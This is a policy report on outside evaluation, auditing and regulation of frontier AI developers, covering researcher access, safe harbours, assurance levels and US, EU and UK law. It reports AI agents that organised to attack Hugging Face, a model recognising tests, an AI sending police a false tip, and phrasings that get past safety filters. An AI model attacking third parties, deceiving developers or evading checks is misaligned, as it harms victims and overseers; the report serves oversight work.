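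The developer may also change the safeguards after the tests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI found a flaw in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify the final version, so it had to take the company's word for the fix. The fix may have worked, as Transformer acknowledges, but OpenAI had no obligation to prove it, or to delay the release if the testers were unhappy.

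A researcher with access to a model's internals can examine the numbers it computes between reading a request and answering it. She might find a pattern that appears whenever the model recognises a test, even if its answer never mentions the test. This would help with one of the hardest problems in evaluation, though nobody can yet interpret these numbers reliably. She also can't learn from them how the company has used the model.

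She can learn that from staff and logs, but she may still need the other kinds of access. The investigators at OpenAI had the deepest access on the list but did not have the model itself. They could read that an agent had joined the attack, but could not put a copy of it in a slightly different situation to see if it would refuse. So a developer can truthfully say it gave outsiders deep access while withholding what they need to answer a particular question.

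### Protection for researchers without an invitation

Most scientists work outside companies such as OpenAI and use public accounts to study AI models. A company's terms of service may forbid them to try to get past a model's safeguards, which some safety research requires. A researcher who does so anyway may lose her account or, in principle, be sued.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer outside researchers a legal and technical safe harbour. The legal part is a promise not to sue people for safety research done in good faith, and the technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws, modelled on computer security, where researchers usually tell a company about a weakness privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. They called for a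 standard report form, programmes at each developer that accept many kinds of flaw, and a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

Sharing reports is especially important for AI because models from different companies often have the same weaknesses. Suppose a chemist finds a phrasing that makes one company's model explain how to produce a poison. The same phrasing may work on four other models. Without a shared system, she has to test all five, which puts five accounts at risk, and then find somebody at each company who will read her message. If she publishes instead, she may help a poisoner before the companies can react.

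OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted something narrower than a safe harbour, offering outsiders money for finding ways past their safeguards. These schemes reward finding the flaws a company has asked about, so they do little for a researcher who suspects that a model gives poor advice to the elderly. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still recommended that developers and policymakers introduce safe harbours. They wanted the protection to depend on researchers following established good practice, and they did not want it to leave victims with no one to hold liable.

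Those conditions also address the most obvious objection, that criminals would call themselves researchers, because a thief who attacks a real bank would not meet them. A more important limitation is that a safe harbour only protects people who use access they already have, so it would not have helped anyone learn about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### What fully open models allow

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can run and examine them. A few go further, including Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, which releases its Olmo models with their training data, code, and checkpoints saved during training. Outsiders can then study both how a model behaves and how it came to behave that way.

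Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives several examples. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data and found that paraphrased benchmark questions can make models' improvement look larger than it is. Outsiders who suspect this of a closed model can't search its training data to check. Another group, at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities, used Olmo models to study demographic bias in clinical uses. They also examined whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. A third group traced how a model reasons about drug names.

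Ai2 has an interest in promoting open models, but it is hard to see how anyone could have done the Arb study without the training data. The results are hard to apply to frontier models, because Olmo models are much smaller and less capable, and a frontier developer may filter its data more carefully or train on it differently. The study is good evidence that paraphrased questions can inflate scores, but it doesn't show whether they inflated the score of a particular closed model.

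Open models are least useful for studying abilities that only the most capable systems have. Nobody could have learned from a small model that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack a company. If a developer published the weights of a model able to do that, scientists could study it properly, but anyone who wanted to repeat the attack would also have access to it, and the developer could not take the weights back.

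### Who pays, and who can end the work

METR followed its usual policy and took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days, which is more than a tenth of the Royal Statistical Society's annual income. Few universities could have paid that much, so an investigator who refused all help from the company might not have been able to read the evidence.

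Donors outside the laboratories can influence which questions researchers ask by choosing what to fund, even if they never interfere with a result. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) made a similar complaint about policy advice. It said that billionaires, most of them associated with the effective altruism movement, were paying for policy fellows who steered the American and British governments towards existential risk.

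The same article describes the case of the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered staff to repeat salmonella tests until one came back negative. Nine people died. If a test detects contamination 80% of the time, five tests of a contaminated batch have a 67% chance of producing at least one clean result. Hiring an outside laboratory would not solve the problem if the company could choose which results to publish. An evaluator's independence therefore depends as much on the terms of publication as on who pays the evaluator.

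AISI is publicly funded, but its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from it. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Trump administration had told both companies to hold back their models until American authorities judged them secure.

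The US administration reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models within weeks, according to The Straits Times's *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Asked by reporters how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

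Outside research also depends on company employees who are willing to help. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

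Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential. OpenAI says it remains committed to working with outside evaluators, and a company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But whatever the three former employees did, their former colleagues now have a reason to say less when an investigator asks questions. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating exactly what its staff may share.

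There were also few people to do this research. In May 2024, 25 leading AI scientists estimated that 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. The estimate is dated, because AI research has changed a great deal since then. It also includes papers by company employees, so the share from independent researchers must have been smaller.

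### When safety rules shut out scientists

Restrictions that keep a powerful model from dangerous people can also keep it from researchers who study its risks. One example is the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. NDTV Profit reports that the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

A rule based on nationality stops a Canadian professor of computer security as well as a foreign spy. It would also prevent a French doctoral student in California from repeating a test her American supervisor had just run. If a suspension begins when a research group has completed half its trials, the group cannot finish the rest on another model, because the two halves would not be comparable. The group may have to discard months of work, and other scientists lose the chance to check its results.

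Automatic safeguards cause similar problems on a smaller scale. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the attack, filters designed to stop hackers interfered. OpenAI gave them an unfiltered version, and they called this access crucial to their work. An ordinary researcher would probably not have received it. Developers could exempt researchers they have vetted, which would be better than excluding everyone but would let a company choose who examines it. A university or a public body could do the vetting instead.

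### The laboratories' case

The developers have good reasons to keep some control. They have the computing power, and their staff know what the data mean. For much of the investigation, Wijk and colleagues thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. An outsider working alone from leaked files might have published the mistake.

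Wide access would also create risks. The more people who have copies of the weights, the more chances a thief could have to steal them. A company's logs contain private conversations, and may also contain details of a cyberattack that reveal weaknesses in other companies' systems. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, agree that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

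These are mainly arguments against giving access to many people. OpenAI let three investigators read over a thousand unredacted transcripts on its premises and lent them the computing power to do so. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. A developer that could do this for a buyer would need to explain why it couldn't do the same for a safety researcher.

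The developers can also say that the public knows about these incidents because they published them. OpenAI reported its own failures at length and invited outsiders in during its investigation. It deserves credit for this, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI's disclosure is only weak evidence that a company would report an incident nobody else had noticed.

If companies that disclose incidents receive nothing but criticism, they may stop disclosing them. With this in mind, the investigators wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing the report, though they stood by their conclusions. They were right to say so, because they could investigate only where a developer invited them and had to consider, as they wrote, whether they would be invited again.

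## Proposals for outside audit of AI developers

METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them. Regular audits would make such scrutiny routine, and some American legislators want to make it compulsory for the largest developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such audits, which covers frontier developers. In September, California adopted two laws on AI auditors, and these apply to AI of every kind.

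### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information would check a developer's claims and practices on deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. More than 40 people contributed to the plan, including some who work for METR and other organisations that might carry out the audits. Those contributors have an interest in the idea, but they also know unusually well how testing works now.

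Under these proposals, auditors would examine the whole company, because an audit of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the company. A developer may guard its main product well and be careless with an internal prototype. An audit of OpenAI's public products, for example, would have missed the research model OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company may also change a filter the week after an audit. It may protect its public service better than the computers that store its models' weights, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

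Many industries accepted strict outside checks only after people had died. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines after a sulfanilamide drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception, since industry leaders campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed flying would never reach its commercial potential without federal action on safety.

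Brundage and colleagues also draw warnings from these industries. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Financial auditors can miss huge frauds even with access to a company's confidential information, as they did at Enron and Wirecard.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because an audit can take three weeks or several years, and a reader needs to know which kind a company has had. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on heavy investment beginning soon.

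| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

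A developer might claim that its model's safeguards block at least 99% of requests for help writing ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

At AAL-1, a small team can question several versions of the model and switch the safety filters on and off. It sends 300 requests of its own. With the filters off, the model writes working ransomware, so preventing this depends on the filters. With them on, the team gets nothing useful, which by the rule of three puts the success rate for similar requests below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The team also reads some internal documents and interviews key staff, but takes most of what they say on trust. It doesn't know whether customers get the same version, or whether a more skilled criminal would get past the filters.

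At AAL-2, the team has months, some access to the model's internals, and samples of the training and testing logs. It repeats some of the developer's own tests, and might discover that the company ran twelve tests and published only the best three results. It also compares statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model it tested. But if the company runs 200 versions for different customers and has turned the filter off in two of them, a team that examines 20 at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. The team also assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

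At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and may examine any system or decision. They could inspect all 200 versions. If the company loosened the filter in March because customers had complained, automatic monitoring would detect the change, and the company's certificate would be downgraded until the auditors had reviewed the change. They would also track the company's use of computing power to check that nobody had secretly trained a large model. The main remaining doubt is whether a determined company has tampered with the monitoring.

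At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect without notice, use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to people who report hidden computers. They could find a secret copy of the model running without its filter. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even then, the company might evade the auditors with a method they had not anticipated.

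The assurance levels mainly describe how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor, whether by accident or on purpose. They do not describe how safe the company is, although a member of the public could easily take "very high assurance" to mean "very safe". An auditor could in principle conclude at AAL-4 that the safeguards are terrible. No level can rule out the discovery of a new phrasing that gets past every version of the filter.

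Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Real investigations may not fit a single level. For example, the METR and Redwood investigators read far more internal evidence than AAL-1 requires, but they had less time and could not test the main model.

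### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers. The government sets the goal, and competing IVOs work out how to test whether a company has met it. Fathom, an American non-profit, developed the idea and is the official source of one of the Californian laws, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

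American legislators have produced four measures on AI audits, and only two of them would make a developer have one.

| Measure | What it does | Must developers have an audit? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state designates qualified IVOs | No | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The state registers AI auditors and sets rules for them | No | Signed 9 September 2026; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
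| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers have an independent audit every year | Yes | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The federal government licenses IVOs | Yes, the largest ones | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee in mid-September |

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of failures such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

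A voluntary audit offers a developer modest benefits. If someone sues the developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A good audit may also reassure customers. Both benefits appeal most to companies that expect to do well in an audit, so the developers with the worst safeguards may never volunteer.

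AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of whether an AI system has the controls that state law requires. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who had a major part in the same work at the audited company in the past year. Their reports must state what they could not assess and what evidence they lacked. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

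An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer, where pay is high, could therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

### The federal bill and Illinois

The federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft would require large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The IVO would check whether a developer's published plan for managing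 catastrophic risk was adequate and whether the developer followed it. It would then report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which cited the sponsors' summary.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft bill set the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue, with audits twice a year. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a developer at that threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue. The draft's penalty was also $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company could treat one such fine as a business expense, although repeated violations would cost more.

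Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into 11 bills. The safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, keeps independent audits and gives larger developers heavier duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena reported on 17 September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the 11 bills could be combined in time for a vote in December.

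The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the June draft appeared. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent audits as the main difference between SB 315 and the earlier frontier laws in California and New York. Illinois could therefore have compulsory audits before the California agency designates its first IVO. But Trahan's office said the federal proposal would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of all three states, so Congress could replace the Illinois requirement before it has been tried.

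### Voluntary promises

Some developers have promised outside scrutiny without waiting for a law. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within a developer, and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

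On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and rival companies, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported the signing under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

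An embedded evaluator would have time to clear up misunderstandings like the one that lasted until the METR and Redwood investigators' third visit to OpenAI. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them, and financial auditing has rules against this kind of familiarity. The company can also ask evaluators to leave if it grants them access voluntarily.

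To judge whether the companies have kept these promises, the public would need to know who the evaluators are, what they may see, who can dismiss them and whether they can publish without permission. The phrase "external auditor" is also unclear on its own, because a company could truthfully use it for someone hired to do either a three-week AAL-1 audit or a three-year AAL-3 audit.

### Who pays the auditor

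Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that soon failed. Financial auditing has the same weakness, because companies pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues use Enron and Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

SB 813 forbids the crudest form of this conflict, a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a company in the hope of being rehired. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Auditors of frontier AI would find it hard to stay under this limit because there are so few developers. If six developers paid one firm equally and it had no other clients, each would provide nearly 17% of its income.

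Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for audits instead of developers, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, or that a regulator could pay from a fund or an industry levy. They found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not choose between them, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Their plan requires someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 and above. An IVO that accepts a developer's money, as SB 813 allows, could therefore offer no more than AAL-2.

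Fathom (2026) argues instead that the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, because the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This might work for common failures, but the bill is about catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose each client of a lax verifier has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of a strict one has a 0.2% chance. After auditing three developers for five years, the lax verifier would still have a 74% chance of a clean record, compared with 97% for the strict one. In most cases the government would have no grounds to tell the two apart, and when it did, a catastrophe would already have happened.

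A regulator would learn more by checking the audits. After Enron, Congress created a board that oversees the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI. Such a board could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reached the same conclusion. It could also watch for smaller failures, such as safeguards that outsiders break soon after auditors approve them.

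### Whether the tests are good enough

An accountant can confirm a company's bank balance with the bank, but nobody holds a comparable record of whether an AI model is safe. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related problem when it opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told a committee that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register of auditors without such standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal.

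Supporters of the federal proposal accept that the science is immature but see this as a reason to use private verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that verifiers are necessary because the right tests do not exist yet and somebody has to develop them quickly. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing one testing method into law, so that competing verifiers can improve theirs.

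Competition among verifiers could improve the tests, but it could also reward the verifier that is easiest to satisfy. A developer that consulted several verifiers before hiring one would be acting much as the peanut company did with its salmonella tests. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts partly to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient verifier.

The objection is much stronger against auditors who would certify that a model is safe than against those who check facts. An auditor needs no new science to find out whether a company ran the tests it described, left out bad results, or released a model before its safety team had approved it. These facts are worth knowing, and the first AI audits could concentrate on them.

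But a company can fully comply with a bad policy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require developers to have some kind of policy. If an auditor checks a developer only against its own promises, the easiest way to pass is to promise very little. The federal proposal would therefore have the IVO judge whether the policy is adequate, but there is still no agreement on what counts as adequate.

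### Finding enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test frontier AI for safety have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. AISI was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. These organisations could not audit every frontier developer at the highest levels, but Brundage and colleagues think broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable if auditors also recruit from universities, accounting firms and computer security companies.

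Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Excluding them all might leave too few people, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company but let other team members keep shares they disclose. This compromise is reasonable when a shareholding engineer checks one technical detail, but it would be a poor one if that engineer did most of the work and the lead auditor only signed the report.

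Fear of lawsuits could also keep auditors away from the most dangerous systems, where they would be most useful. A company might sue over an unfavorable report that lowered its share price, and victims might sue over a favorable one that turned out to be wrong. The June draft would have shielded IVOs from liability, according to IAPP. Such a shield would attract more auditors but give them less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors only the conditional protection they propose for outside researchers.

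### What a certificate tells the public

Financial auditors have long struggled with what they call the expectations gap. Many people believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. The gap would probably be wider for AI. For example, a developer could truthfully advertise its model as "independently audited" after an AAL-1 audit of a version it had since replaced.

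Brundage and colleagues' main remedy is to include the assurance level, the scope and any exclusions in every audit report. They would let a company publish a summary if the auditor states that it is fair. They also want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. California's laws require the state to say online that it does not endorse any AI system or auditor, but few people who see an advertisement will visit the agency's website.

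These measures would help an insurer or a hospital that reads the report, but not someone who sees only a badge on an app. A simple rule could reduce this problem by requiring any company that advertises an audit to state its date, its level and the model version in the same advertisement. People could then tell if the audit was old or covered a version no longer sold.

### What statistical societies could contribute

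Much of what Brundage and colleagues ask of auditors is good statistical practice. They want auditors to write down their questions and criteria before seeing the results, sample a company's logs at random, and measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

A statistician could estimate how many faults the auditors have missed. Suppose two teams examine the same safeguards separately, each finds ten faults, and five are on both lists. The second team found half of the faults the first team found. If the teams worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the second team probably found about half of all the faults. That makes roughly 20 in total, and the teams found 15 between them, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Real faults vary in difficulty, and both teams will tend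 to miss the hardest ones, so the true total is probably higher.

A society could write standards for sampling and reporting in audits, train auditors to follow them, or accredit auditors who can. In its 2025 position paper, the Royal Statistical Society saw a role for itself in accrediting university degrees in AI, which is close to accrediting auditors, although these degrees are not auditing qualifications. The society has experience of holding practitioners to a standard, since it can strike Chartered Statisticians off its register. The American Statistical Association has proposed voluntary guidelines for testing models and stating uncertainty, which auditors could use as a standard for developers, but neither society's proposal includes an offer to train or accredit AI auditors.

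Statistical training alone would not be enough for a full audit. Someone who knows how to sample logs may not know how to get ransomware past a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate for all auditors, with additional ones for specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A statistical society could help with the basic certificate and leave the specialist ones to experts in those fields.

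California's AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet its independence rules by following their own profession's code, but gives statisticians no equivalent. Under SB 813, the agency must consider existing standards, including those of independent experts, when it writes its criteria for IVOs. A statistical society could therefore influence who qualifies by publishing a good standard for AI audits before the deadline of 1 January 2028, even if it never accredited an auditor itself.

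## Proposals for state regulation of frontier developers

Auditors can check developers against a standard, but someone has to write the standard and decide what happens to developers that don't meet it. Several governments have started to do this for frontier systems, and much of the debate about how to do it goes back to a 2023 paper.

### Why frontier models might need their own rules

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that the most capable models could endanger public safety in ways that call for special rules. A model may have a dangerous ability that its developer neither intended nor noticed. Once millions of people can use the model, the developer can't reliably stop some of them from misusing it. And if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, nobody can recall every copy.

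They therefore wanted regulation to begin before release. AI researchers, consumer representatives and other outsiders would help write safety standards, which governments could later make binding. Developers would register and report to a regulator, and the law would protect employees who disclosed dangers. Enforcement would involve fining developers that broke the standards or, for the riskiest work, requiring a licence.

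Under these standards, a model's release would depend on its assessed risk. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant could help create vaccines but could also predict which germs would evade them. Its developer might release it with strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. In another, an assistant could design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture. Its developer should keep it locked up and consider deleting it.

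The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they did not all endorse every claim. They included Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel in 2009, and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, who later led the plan for AI audits. The authors thought licences could be excessive for the models of 2023 and warned that premature rules might be hard to change.

### Which developers the law covers

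Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so legislators usually count the arithmetic operations that go into training it. A developer can estimate these in advance with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ and California's is 10²⁶, so the model's developer would have special duties in the EU but not in California. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, is about this size.

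The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in three years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵, and California's law would not cover the new model. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cover many harmless models. The EU partly solves this problem by letting officials designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk because of what the model can do, and by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model doesn't belong in that category.

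Legal duties can also depend on the characteristics of the company. California puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above the threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. This spares start-ups, but revenue does not measure capability. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it on one very large model and sold nothing would be exempt from those duties.

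### Reports, tests and licences

A duty to report places little burden on a developer, but it depends on the developer noticing the incident. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at a security company, says that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days. Under a 15-day rule, the report could legally have arrived 87 days after the event.

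The tip might not count as an incident under the Californian law. Three of the law's four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that even the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, since it injured nobody.

A licence is much stricter, because the developer has to wait for a regulator's approval. But tests for dangerous abilities can pass dangerous models and fail safe ones. If two models in 100 are dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 90% of dangerous models but also fail 10% of safe ones, the regulator would refuse about 12 licences, about ten of them by mistake. If a refusal means three more months of testing, the delay may be worth accepting to stop a catastrophe. The loss would be much greater if the safe models were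 never released.

Requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that most of the agents ran on. Anderljung and colleagues had recognised that models could do harm before release, and suggested that governments might license development too. They pointed out that American law already requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and registration for most people who hold certain dangerous germs.

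The White House has tried a weaker approach, asking leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release but keeping the details of the assessment secret, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. In May, while officials were still discussing the idea, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if a bad result has no consequences.

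### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case and may not run the platform until a regulator accepts it.

The developer of a frontier model might claim that releasing it will not help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It could support this by arguing that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that filters block requests for the rest. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as tests with the filters off and attempts by experts to get past them. The developer also has to show how the safeguards work together. Two filters that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99% if their failures were independent,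 but little more than 90% if both missed the same cleverly worded requests.

A reviewer can challenge each step of such an argument, which is harder to do with a list of test scores. But the developer chooses what to argue and may overlook a danger, so the choice of reviewer matters. The company's own safety team has the evidence but is not independent. AISI has the skill but sees only what developers agree to show it. An auditor that the developer pays may hesitate to reject the case. One solution would be for a regulator to decide, with outside scientists looking for gaps, much as a journal editor uses referees.

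### The law at the end of 2026

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. These developers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and, if necessary, restrict the model or order it off the market.

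A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the Commission. Its members must be independent of AI developers, and they serve as individuals, not as delegates of a university or society. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, they can send the Commission a formal alert. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer, and the Commission may appoint them to evaluate the model. Of the laws described here, this one gives independent scientists the clearest route to a company's evidence, though the Commission decides whether to act on what they say. The duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a prototype for internal research.

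California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't set a level of safety they must reach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Britain has no law specifically for frontier developers and leaves most AI to sector regulators.

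The table shows the main duties of a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion and a new model above 10²⁶ operations.

| Place | Before release | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $600 million |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
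| New York (from 2027) | Much the same as California, and register with the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| UK | Nothing specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |

None of these places requires a licence.

### Britain's four guardrails

Pressure for a British law grew after the Hugging Face attack. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator, mainly to protect people's rights.

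On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI might improve itself with little or no human involvement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government published four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree to:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
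- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027.

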